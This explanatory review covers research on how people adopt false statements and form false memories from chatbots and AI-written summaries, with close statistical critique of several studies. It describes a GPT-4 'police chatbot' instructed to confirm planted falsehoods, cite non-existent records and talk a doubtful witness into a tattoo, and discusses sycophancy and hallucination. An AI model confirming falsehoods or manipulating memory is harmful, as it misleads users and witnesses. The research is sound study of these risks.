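# How people come to believe false statements from AI-written text and chatbots

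## How false information enters memory and belief

A large language model is an AI system that learns from text and writes text in reply to a prompt. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Both can produce false statements in fluent prose. People who read such statements sometimes later report them as true, or remember events that never happened. Psychologists had studied such errors for almost fifty years before chatbots became common, using films of accidents, short stories and lists of trivia. Researchers who study AI text have adopted most of their concepts and methods.

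Suppose a witness sees a shop robbery in which the robbers arrive on foot. An interviewer asks her whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off their car. Because the question is about the camera, she tries to remember a camera and accepts the car without checking whether she remembers it. A week later she may say that the robbers came by car, and may feel that she saw it. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used this question in an experiment on interviews by chatbots, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, but the technique is much older.

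### The misinformation experiment

In the standard experiment, participants watch an event, usually in a film or a series of slides. They then read or hear a false detail about it, in a question or in somebody else's account. Later they take a memory test that includes questions about the false details, called critical items. A "yes" to a critical item counts as a false memory. Some people say yes without any prompting, so a control group takes the same test without having been given the false detail. Psychologists call the memory distortion caused by the false detail the misinformation effect.

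The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus developed the design in the 1970s. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film contained none, and nobody had mentioned any before then. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the controls. The word "smashed" seems to have led some students to remember a worse accident and add the broken glass they would expect from it.

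In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed that a question can lead people to report seeing an object that was never there. After 150 students watched a film showing a white sports car, half of them read a question about the car's speed as it passed a barn, though the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the students whose question did not mention one.

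The word "barn" may merely have sounded familiar by then. To check this, Loftus asked some people directly whether they had seen objects that were absent from a film, and asked others questions that assumed the objects were there. A week later, 29.2% of the people asked the loaded questions said they had seen the absent objects, compared with 15.6% of those asked directly and 8.4% of those asked neither kind of question. Mentioning an object therefore raised the rate of false reports, and assuming it existed nearly doubled the rate compared with asking about it directly.

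In the best-known version, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978, *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*) showed students slides of a red car stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. A question afterwards mentioned one of the two signs in passing. Twenty minutes later, the students had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

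The 41% is harder to interpret, because a student might remember the stop sign and still go along with the questionnaire. Loftus and colleagues tested for this by explaining the trick to a new group at the end and asking which sign they had seen and which sign the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only 12% gave the correct account. That is some evidence that they were not just going along with the questionnaire, but the group contained just 17 people. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) ran a better test by repeating the experiment online and having participants bet points on their answers. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so going along with the suggestion probably explains part of it.

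Many students may also never have noticed the sign, in which case the question filled a gap in their memory rather than changing it. The 1978 team asked students to draw the scene from memory, and 45% included the correct sign. Some of the others may have noticed it and left it out, but gap-filling must account for at least some of the errors. The distinction may not matter much for a person who later relies on the false detail.

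The misinformation effect is very well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found an average effect of g = 0.735, which is a gap of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation between misled and control participants. Results varied so much between studies that the effect may be several related effects. I would therefore not expect a percentage from one film and one questionnaire to carry over to other settings.

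### Source monitoring

Loftus and Palmer suspected that what people see and what they hear about it afterwards merge over time, until they can't tell which details came from which source. Psychologists now call telling these sources apart source monitoring. According to the main theory, which Smołka and Rubínová (2026) explain in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, memories don't include a record of their origin. People infer the origin when they remember, from clues such as how vivid the detail is and how clearly they can place it in the scene. A witness who pictured the car while answering the question about the camera can therefore mistake that mental image for something she saw.

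If that is right, people should make fewer errors when they have a reason to think about sources, and the misinformation effect does tend to shrink when researchers ask participants where they encountered each detail. Errors should also be more common when two sources are hard to tell apart. Smołka and Rubínová showed 309 people four similar films of surveillance missions, then played them a recording in which someone else described the first mission and got parts of it wrong. Some of the false details were new, and some came from the other three films. Participants found the new details easier to resist than the ones they had seen in a different film.

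People are more easily misled about events they only half remember, because they are less likely to notice that the new information conflicts with what they saw. In the traffic sign experiments, misled students chose correctly 46% of the time if the misleading question came straight after the slides, but only 31.5% of the time if it came after a delay, just before the test. Repeating false information also makes false memories more likely. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which three exposures to false details about a filmed burglary produced more false memories than one.

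Warnings help only some of the time. Smołka and Rubínová told some participants that other people's reports might contain errors. The warning reduced false answers when participants had to recognise details, but made no difference when they had to recall the mission themselves. In earlier experiments by Echterhoff and colleagues, warned participants also began to reject true details from the suspect source.

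### Repetition and processing fluency

A witness can check a false suggestion about an event against their own memory of it. Most false statements that people read are about things they never saw, such as history or medicine, and research on these statements focuses on whether they seem true.

Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues were among the first to show this, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*. They had people rate the validity of statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then had the same people rate a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false.

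Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and after correcting for this they estimated a modest effect of g = 0.37. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

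The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a person reads and understands something. Familiar statements take less effort, and true statements are often familiar, so ease is a reasonable sign of truth in daily life. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause.

A classic way to test whether ease of reading affects belief is to keep the wording the same and change the print. People judge a claim more likely to be true when the colour of its text contrasts clearly with the background, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* recounts. Legibility has no bearing on truth, so the feeling of ease must be what makes the claim more believable. Ye and colleagues also point to research in which the effect of repetition reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood.

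Fluency may only partly explain why a statement seems true. According to a rival account, which Ye and colleagues call the referential theory, a statement seems true when its ideas are linked coherently in memory, and repetition strengthens those links. The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis, since clear print makes a sentence easier to read without connecting any ideas.

Repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and it has less influence on people who judge a statement's accuracy when they first encounter it.

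### Knowledge neglect

These effects often extend to subjects the reader knows about. Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" when people accept a false claim despite knowing enough to reject it.

The classic evidence comes from studies of fiction. In *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger had people read short stories containing information about the real world and then take a general knowledge test. Readers used information from the stories to answer the questions. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues had participants answer general knowledge questions two weeks before reading stories that contained errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants gave some of the stories' wrong answers to questions they had previously got right, even ones they had answered with the highest confidence.

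Getting readers to be more careful has proved hard. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the errors just as much. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for checking, did not help either. In *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, people given more time reproduced more of the errors. Readers reproduced fewer errors when they had to mark whether each sentence contained a mistake. It seems that people mostly do not look for errors, though they can often catch one when they do.

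There is a live dispute about how far knowledge protects people from repetition. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues argued that a feeling of ease can pre-empt the search for knowledge. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease settles the matter, and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they call a false statement true is

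(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G].

If ease comes first, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

Repetition raises F. The two formulas differ most when the reader is certain to retrieve the fact (K = 1). The first then gives zero no matter how often the statement appears, while the second gives F.

Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refined both models, and the new versions fitted the older data about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to tell the two apart, supported the knowledge-first model. This makes it less likely that repetition can override what people firmly know when they are judging whether a statement is true. The problem with the stories remains, because their readers were following a plot and had no particular reason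 to consult what they knew.

### Four ways to be misled

These experiments measure four different outcomes. A veracity judgment is a person's rating of whether a statement is true, made while looking at it. A change in belief is the difference between what a person thought before and after exposure. Misinformation reliance is the use of a false claim in later reasoning. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree with conclusions that follow from the claim. A false memory is a report of having seen or read something that was not in the original event or text. People adopt a false statement if they treat it as true after exposure, whether in memory, belief or reasoning.

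Suppose the witness to the robbery reads a summary containing the false sentence "The robbers left their car in front of the store." She could respond like this:

| Outcome | Question to the witness | Her answer | Does the false sentence affect her answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracity judgment | Is this sentence true? (She is looking at it.) | "Probably not. I think they walked." | No |
| Changed belief | How likely is it that they came by car? (Before reading, and a week after.) | 10% before, 50% after | Yes |
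| Misinformation reliance | Should the police check traffic cameras for their car? | "Yes, that might find them." | Yes |
| False memory | Did you see their car in front of the store? | "No, I only read about it." | No |

She doubted the sentence when she read it, but her doubt faded faster than her memory of the sentence. Her source monitoring is intact because she knows she read about the car in the summary, but she now treats the summary as evidence. Another reader might read the sentence without questioning it and later be sure that she saw the car herself.

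The choice of measure can greatly change a result. Loftus and Sutton's history describes a study by Shaw and Porter, who used suggestive interviews to persuade people that they had committed a crime in adolescence. The original analysis classified 70% of participants as having false memories. A re-analysis with different criteria classified 26% as having false memories and 43% as having false beliefs. People also sometimes keep relying on a detail after they learn that it was false and stop believing it.

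Measuring a witness's belief beforehand can itself affect what the witness later reports. Asking how likely it is that the robbers came by car requires mentioning a car, and Loftus's results with direct questions show that a mention alone can produce some false reports.

### Why language models raise the question

Language models combine several conditions that make people easier to mislead. Their prose is usually easy to read whether or not it is accurate, although separate experiments are needed to show whether fluency explains belief in AI text. A chatbot replies immediately, so it can repeat a false detail in new words before the user has checked it. Models also hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements without being asked to, so users can encounter misinformation that nobody intended to spread. People also write fluent, confident falsehoods, and only a direct comparison can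 show whether AI text is more misleading. Conversation adds the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Chan and colleagues connect this to earlier research on witness interviews, in which confirming feedback increased people's false memories and their confidence in them. If a witness wrongly mentions a car, a sycophantic chatbot may confirm the error and add plausible new details about the car.

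## False memories after an interview by a chatbot

Chan and colleagues built a chatbot that deliberately confirmed witnesses' errors and added to them, as a sycophantic chatbot might do by accident. It interviewed people who had just watched a film of a robbery, and the team counted their false memories straight afterwards and again a week later.

### The robbery interview

The team recruited 200 adults online and told them, as a cover story, that the study was about how people react to video coverage of a crime. Everyone watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera recording of an armed robbery in a shop, which they could not pause. They then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes to create a delay before the questions. After the game, the researchers split them at random into four groups of 50.

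The control group had no interview. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions. Twenty were ordinary, such as whether there was a security guard. The other five were worded as if a false detail were true: that the robbers came by car, that one of them pulled a knife on a customer, that the cash went into a backpack, that one robber wore a brown hoodie and that one had a tattoo. A third group got the same 25 questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot. It followed a script and moved on to the next question whatever they answered. The fourth group also answered questions from an "AI police chatbot", but GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a reply to each answer.

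After playing more Pac-Man, all four groups took a memory test of 25 new questions. Five were critical items, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and an answer above 4 on a critical item counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people took the same test again.

Chan and colleagues wrote GPT-4's instructions so that its replies would strengthen the false details. It had to assess each answer in up to 60 words. If the answer matched the truth or the false detail in a misleading question, GPT-4 was to use a phrase such as "in line with the evidence". Otherwise it was to use a phrase such as "not consistent with what most people said". The prompt usually also told it to confirm events in detail and allowed it to add its own observations. The researchers supplied the false details, so these were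 not hallucinations.

One participant answered yes to the question about a camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off their car. GPT-4 said this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

Another, more careful participant was asked whether a customer got down on the ground when threatened by "the robber with the tattoo", and wrote that they weren't sure any robber had one. They were right to doubt the tattoo, but GPT-4 replied that the answer "does not coincide with the records we have", suggested that the tattoo might have been hard to notice, and added that few people had observed it. On the memory test a few minutes later, the participant reported having seen a tattoo.

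### Counting the false memories

The table gives the average number of false memories per person, out of a possible five.

| Group | At once | After a week | Gap over control at once | Gap over control after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no interview) | 0.54 | 1.02 | – | – |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.28 | 0.82 |

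Straight after the interview, the GPT-4 group had over three times as many false memories as the control group and about 1.7 times as many as the survey group.

Chan and colleagues also express the average of 1.82 false memories as 36.4%, which is 1.82 divided by the five critical items. Their abstract correctly describes this as a share of responses, but elsewhere in the paper they write that 36.4% of users were misled, which can't be right. If only 36.4% of people had any false memories, each of them would need all five to bring the average up to 1.82. The standard deviation would then be about 2.4, but it was actually 1.24. In any set of scores like these, the share of people above zero must be at least the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares. Here that is 3.31 / 4.82, or 69%. So more than two thirds of the GPT-4 group had at least one false memory, and a typical person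 had one or two.

The control group said yes to 10.8% of the critical items without any prompting, so the interview didn't cause all of the false memories in the GPT-4 group. The GPT-4 group's rate was about 26 percentage points higher than the control group's.

More than 60% of the gap in false memories between the GPT-4 group and the control group arose without a language model. Putting misleading questions on a form added 0.54 false memories to the control group's figure. Moving the same questions into a chat window added another 0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.594, where researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant). GPT-4's replies then added 0.48.

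The 0.48 matters most for judging what a language model adds, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Chan and colleagues report p = 0.0395, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. Their methods section names a stricter one, the Bonferroni correction, which would raise the p-value to about 0.2. Under that correction, the p-value for the difference between the GPT-4 and survey groups would be close to 0.05. In the paper's favour, the team registered both predictions before collecting the data.

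### A week later

The number of false memories in the GPT-4 group barely changed over the week, while the number in the control group almost doubled. The gap between them fell from 1.28 items to 0.82, but it was the only difference between groups that was still significant. The GPT-4 group no longer differed significantly from the survey group (p = 0.148) or the scripted chatbot group (p = 0.100).

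After a week, GPT-4's lead over the scripted chatbot had fallen only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.42. The experiment was too small to distinguish a difference of that size reliably from zero, so the result doesn't show that the extra effect of GPT-4's replies had disappeared. The lead over the survey shrank more, from 0.74 to 0.38, because people who had taken the survey made more errors by then.

Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others, perhaps because a conversation is more engaging and people encode the false details more strongly. That is possible, but a constant average doesn't show that individual memories persisted, since some people may have dropped a false detail while others picked one up.

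The control group's rise also has more than one possible cause. Some of it is presumably forgetting, because people who no longer remember how the robbers arrived have less reason to reject a car. The first memory test may have contributed too, because it introduced everyone in the control group to all five false details by asking whether they had seen a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. Loftus's experiments with direct questions suggest that this alone would produce some false reports. Another control group that took the test only after a week would have separated the two causes.

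### What the replies added

Unlike the scripted chatbot, the GPT-4 chatbot judged each answer, repeated the false detail in new words, added details to support it, and referred to police records and other witnesses' reports. Any of these could increase false memories, and none requires a language model.

Confirming feedback is probably the most important factor. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which Zaragoza and colleagues pressed witnesses to make up answers about things they hadn't seen. Witnesses were more likely to later remember their made-up answers as real if the interviewer had confirmed them. This may be another failure of source monitoring. A witness who says yes to the camera question may know at the time that she is guessing. Once the chatbot confirms her guess, she has less reason to doubt it, and a week later she may have forgotten that she guessed.

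Repetition could produce a similar result even if the chatbot doesn't say whether the answer is right. Mitchell and Zaragoza, whose burglary experiment showed that repeated suggestions mislead more people, also found that varying the context of the repetitions matters. According to Chan and colleagues, the variation makes it harder for people to tell where a detail came from. A chatbot that rephrases a false detail from the question in its reply comes close to varying the context, although both mentions occur in the same conversation.

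The tattoo exchange worked differently because the participant had expressed doubt. People can often reject a false suggestion by reasoning that they would have remembered such a thing. GPT-4 replied that the tattoo was easy to miss and that few people had noticed it, so not remembering a tattoo was no longer much evidence that there wasn't one.

Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in the results. This fits the car exchange, but in the tattoo exchange a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the doubtful participant and dropped the claim about the tattoo. In both exchanges, GPT-4 was following instructions to defend a particular falsehood. The experiment shows that a chatbot instructed this way can distort a witness's memory, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary chatbots do so without such instructions.

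A fifth group could have separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of the language model. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could have written a stock reply to each possible answer and had the scripted chatbot send the matching one. If that group had also averaged about 1.8 false memories, the language model would matter mainly because it makes such replies easy to produce. If the average had been closer to 1.3, there would be reason to think GPT-4's ability to respond to a person's exact words made a difference.

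Some participants may also have agreed with the chatbot rather than misremembered. The test asked about memory ("Did you see...?"), but someone who had just heard from a police chatbot that the records showed a tattoo might say yes out of deference to the records. The team didn't ask people where they had learned each detail, or offer a reward for accuracy, as Wiechert and colleagues did in their version of the traffic sign experiment. The second test, a week later and away from the chatbot, makes deference a less likely explanation for the whole effect.

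### Confidence

Chan and colleagues report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group, with average scores of 1.02 and 0.475. The survey group scored 0.838 and the scripted chatbot group 0.811, but all four scores are misleading at face value.

The researchers calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from a person's answer on the seven-point scale. A false memory requires an answer of at least 5, so its confidence is at least 1. An average of 0.475 is possible only if the calculation includes zeros from people or answers that did not count as false memories.

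It isn't clear where the zeros came from. Perhaps people with no false memories scored zero, or answers at the midpoint of the scale did. The zeros can't have come from averaging over all five critical items for everyone, because the control group's score could then have been at most 0.54 × 3 / 5, or 0.32. The published standard errors also imply that the control average covers about 44 people rather than 50, so the calculation seems to leave some people out.

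The confidence score partly reflects the number of false memories. Suppose everyone who has a false memory holds it with a confidence of 2. The average is then 1 in a group where half the people have one and the rest score zero, and 2 in a group where everyone has one. The second group looks twice as confident, although the people with false memories are equally confident in both groups.

The same problem affects the scores after a week, when the GPT-4 group averaged 1.12 and the control group 0.68. GPT-4's praise and invented corroboration may still have made people surer of their errors, and earlier work on confirming feedback makes this plausible. Showing it would require comparing only people who had at least one false memory. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

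### Who was more susceptible

People who had used chatbots less had more false memories, as did people with more experience of AI in general and people more interested in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues suggest that newcomers to chatbots are less sceptical of them, and that general familiarity with AI doesn't teach people about the flaws of language models.

I would treat all of this as exploratory. The team had registered a prediction about age, gender and education, and the paper describes it as supported, but none of these had a significant effect. The three traits that did stand out came from a model with 17 predictors, about one of which would be expected to reach significance by chance. Experience with chatbots and experience with AI are also probably correlated, and a model that includes two closely correlated predictors can give them large effects in opposite directions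 that disappear in the next sample.

The published results show which people had more false memories, but they don't show which people the chatbot affected more. That would require a statistical model with terms for whether a trait made a bigger difference in the GPT-4 group than in the others, and the published table contains no such terms.

### Chatbots without instructions to mislead

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, studied a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use. They showed 28 people a silent 36-second recording from a convenience store, in which someone in a helmet enters, people fall down, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls across the floor. Fifteen minutes later, each participant wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. After another hour, they answered 50 factual questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

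Thirteen of them used GPT-4 with no special instructions. The other fifteen used a version that followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. This version asked for a full account first, then asked one question at a time. It was supposed to use the witness's own words for people and objects, accept uncertainty without pressing, and never introduce a detail. The final statement could include only what the witness had reported.

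The two groups scored almost the same, with 24.23 correct answers for the default version and 24.20 for the guided one. This is weak evidence that the protocol makes no difference, since with so few people the true gap could be around three points in either direction. The study also can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed anyone's memory, because every participant used it and nobody took a test beforehand. Zhou and colleagues had considered an earlier test, but their pilot study suggested that the questions could alter what people remembered. The researchers also planted no false details, so there is no count of false memories to compare with Chan's.

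The default group did judge the intruder more harshly (p = 0.043), but the researchers compared four attitudes, and this difference would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. In the guided group, people who felt they had a clear picture of the event also tended to score better on the factual questions (correlation 0.55). Zhou and colleagues found no such link in the default group. A correlation from 15 people is very imprecise, and finding it in only one of two small groups doesn't establish that the groups differ, so this result doesn't show that careful questioning gives witnesses a better sense of how much they really remember.

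In interviews with participants, one person said they had noticed that the default GPT-4 had added voices to a silent film, and had got it to correct the statement. The same person was unsure about other possible additions and "didn't know how to correct" them. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly found that people caught additions that were plainly wrong, such as sounds or a fire, but tended to blame their own memory when GPT-4 got the number of people or the colour of their clothes wrong. This fits the older research on half-remembered events.

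GPT-4 sometimes raised details that witnesses hadn't mentioned, even without instructions to mislead them. One participant recalled being asked whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout, and found such questions helpful because they pointed to aspects of the event that the participant had ignored.

Another participant used the guided version, which was instructed not to evaluate answers, and assumed an answer was right because "it didn't say I was wrong after I said it". If many people expect a chatbot to point out their mistakes, the lack of correction may act as mild confirming feedback, and a neutral protocol can't entirely prevent that.

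People also used GPT-4 differently. Some submitted a statement written entirely by GPT-4, while others wrote their own and asked only for help with the language. One explained that GPT-4 could hardly help with the content because it hadn't watched the video. The group averages therefore combine people who let GPT-4 shape their account with people who hardly used it for the content.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

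No replication of the experiment by Chan and colleagues appears to have been published. In the nearest follow-up from the same laboratory, *Slip Through the Chat*, a misleading chatbot discussed an article with readers instead of interviewing witnesses. No one seems to have compared a language model with a human interviewer who plants the same false details. MIT Media Lab, where most of Chan's team worked, describes AI systems as having an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The witness experiment can't support the word "unprecedented", because a police officer who confirmed false details and cited non-existent records might have misled people at least as often.

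The closest comparison predates today's chatbots. Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime, then had either a person or a small humanoid robot interview them. Some interviews included misleading information. The human interviewers misled people substantially (d = 0.83, or about four fifths of a standard deviation), while the robot had no significant effect. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, a hidden person controlled the robot, both kinds of interviewer used identical scripts, and the researchers told the human interviewers to be as robotic as possible.

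This result is suggestive, but a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the robot's effect at about d = 0.1 and the difference between the two effects just short of significance. A study by Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, as described by Chan and colleagues, points the other way. In it, a social robot gave people false information before a test of their memory for words. This robot influenced them about as much as a human did, and 77% of the false words turned up in their memories.

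Chan's online form also misled people, so whatever explains Bethel's finding, people can be misled without a human in front of them. But a human interviewer may add social pressure, and some people may give in to a person when they would ignore a robot. If so, a chatbot would be less likely to mislead them, though confirming feedback and claims of police authority might help make up for that. Whether people believe the interviewer is human may matter less than expected. In *Look into my eyes*, adult witnesses described an event to an animated avatar. Those who thought a computer controlled it recalled an average of 24.78 correct details, compared with 24.75 for those who thought a human did. But witnesses gave more correct details, and also more incorrect ones, to an avatar without a face than to one that looked human.

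Several experiments have compared language models with people as interviewers of children, without planting any falsehoods. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of an adult and a child. Either a university student or ChatGPT then chose the questions, and a human assistant read ChatGPT's questions aloud. ChatGPT's interviews produced fewer false details overall, but they averaged about 11 questions compared with the students' 23, and the number of false details per question didn't differ significantly. Closed questions, which interviewing guidelines discourage because they invite guessing, made up 63% of ChatGPT's questions and 58% of the students'.

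Newer studies have mixed results. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, GPT-4 was better than both psychologists and untrained people at avoiding questions that offer a choice of answers, provided its prompt was adapted to language models. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, did less well. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) compared language models with trained interviewers. The models drew out more correct details per question, but children also made more errors about central details of the event. However, children recalled events more accurately when a language model had handled the friendly conversation before the memory questions.

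A chatbot that asks neutral questions can help adults recall events accurately. In *Protecting Victim and Witness Statement*, Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021) had 127 people report what they had seen in a video of sexual harassment at work. Their accounts were more accurate when a chatbot asked non-leading follow-up questions than with a questionnaire, a simpler chatbot or a single open question.

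In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) compared a chatbot with human interviewers. Ninety people watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third answered a short series of fixed questions from a chatbot, a third answered similar questions from a person, and the rest gave no early account. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for the human-interviewer group and 38.2 for the group with no early interview. The difference between the chatbot and human-interviewer groups was not statistically significant. Dando and Adam write that both kinds of early interview reduced the number of invented details, but in their table the group with no early interview had the fewest, at 0.73 per person, compared with 0.87 after the chatbot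 and 1.63 after the human interviewer.

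## False memories after reading or discussing an AI-written account

The witnesses in the robbery experiment had watched the event before the chatbot questioned them, but people also use chatbots to go over things they have read. In *Slip Through the Chat*, published in 2025 by several of the same researchers, 180 people read an article. Some then encountered false statements about it, either in an AI-written summary or in a conversation with a chatbot.

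### The article experiment

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which each participant read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short filler task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 36. The control group did nothing further. Two groups read a summary of their article by GPT-4o, a successor to the model in the robbery experiment, and two groups discussed the article with it. In each pair, one group received only accurate information and the other received a mix of true and false points.

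Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points had appeared, and the other five were critical items. People could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and they rated their confidence in each answer.

The group that talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. The abstract describes this group's rate of false recollection as "significantly higher", and according to MIT Media Lab, the comparison is with misinformation delivered as text. Neither source gives the groups' averages, so it's unclear whether the effect was larger or smaller than in the robbery experiment.

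People could wrongly answer "yes" on this test without thinking they remember reading the detail in the article. Suppose the summary mentioned self-checkout tills but the shoplifting article didn't. A summary is supposed to contain only what is in the original, so a reader who remembers the tills from the summary has a fairly good reason to think that the article mentioned them too. A "yes" from that reader counts as a false memory, and the reader has certainly adopted a false statement, but the error comes from trusting the summary rather than confusing it with the article. The same goes for a chatbot that claims to be discussing the article. Asking people where they had read each point would have helped to tell the two errors apart.

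### Whether the misleading summary had an effect

The abstract and the press account seem to conflict on the effect of the misleading summary. It "increased false memory occurrence", according to the abstract, but Hedrih writes that people who read it had slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Both can be true. The abstract uses "significantly" only for the chatbot, so "increased" probably just means the average was higher in this sample. If so, Hedrih's version is more reliable, and the experiment doesn't show that the misleading summary caused any false memories.

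The experiment doesn't show that the summary was harmless either. With 36 people in each group, a difference between two groups has to be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations about 60% of the time, and a misinformation effect of average size (0.735) only about one time in eight. The summary's effect may therefore have been smaller than usual, but could still be large enough to matter.

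Timing may also have weakened the effect. Misinformation distorts memory more when people encounter it after a delay, but the participants read the summary soon after the article, when a sentence that didn't belong would have been relatively easy to spot.

### Why a conversation might mislead more than a summary

The misleading summary and the misleading chatbot came from the same model and concerned the same articles, and both groups took the same test. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of format, but not the effect of any single feature of the format, because a conversation differs from a summary in several ways.

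A conversation probably takes longer than reading a summary, which gives people more time to think about the false points. It may also expose them to each point more than once, since a chatbot can repeat a claim or rephrase it when the user asks about it. Loftus and colleagues write that repeated misinformation is even more persuasive when people meet it in different modalities. This could matter for systems that illustrate their answers, because *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), from the same laboratory, found that AI-edited images also distort memory.

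People also have to reply to a chatbot. A reader can skim a sentence about self-checkout tills, but someone answering a question about them has to think about why they might lead to theft. That person has then partly come up with the explanation themselves, and may later feel that they got it from the article. In the older experiments, witnesses similarly came to remember answers they had made up, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

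Another group could have read transcripts of other people's conversations, seeing the same words and repetitions without writing any replies. If they had formed as many false memories as the people who chatted, taking part in the conversation would not have mattered much. A longer summary that stated each false point several times in different words would have tested repetition separately. Simply recording how long people spent would be less informative, because people who choose to chat for longer may differ in interest or attention.

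Chatting for several minutes might blur people's memory of an article even if everything the chatbot writes is true. The honest groups make it possible to allow for this. Researchers can take the difference between the misleading and honest chatbot groups and subtract the difference between the misleading and honest summary groups, which leaves the extra harm that false points do in a conversation compared with a summary. But this estimate combines the noise of four groups. With 36 people in each, the extra harm would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the two misleading groups directly is more sensitive, but it can't rule out that chatting itself caused the difference.

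GPT-4o wrote both the summary and the chatbot's messages, so the experiment compares two uses of a language model, although MIT Media Lab describes the summary as a "traditional" way of delivering misinformation. A human-written summary with the same errors might have produced more or fewer false memories than either.

### Lower confidence in accurate memories

People who talked with the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest groups.

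That conclusion depends on the comparison group. The honest summary and the honest chatbot reminded people what was in the article, which would tend to make them surer of it. The misleading chatbot may have reminded its users of fewer true points and so raised their confidence less. Only a comparison with the control group, which got no reminder, can show whether the misleading chatbot reduced confidence. Hedrih reports that the misleading chatbot's users had the lowest confidence of all the "treatment conditions", which may or may not include the control group.

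If the chatbot did reduce confidence, one plausible reason is that people noticed that the conversation conflicted with the article and couldn't tell which was wrong. They might then trust their memory less in general, much as the warned participants in Echterhoff's experiments began to reject true details. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, confidence in true memories was about the same in all groups. But Chan and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to confirm correct answers, which may have offset any doubt that its other replies created.

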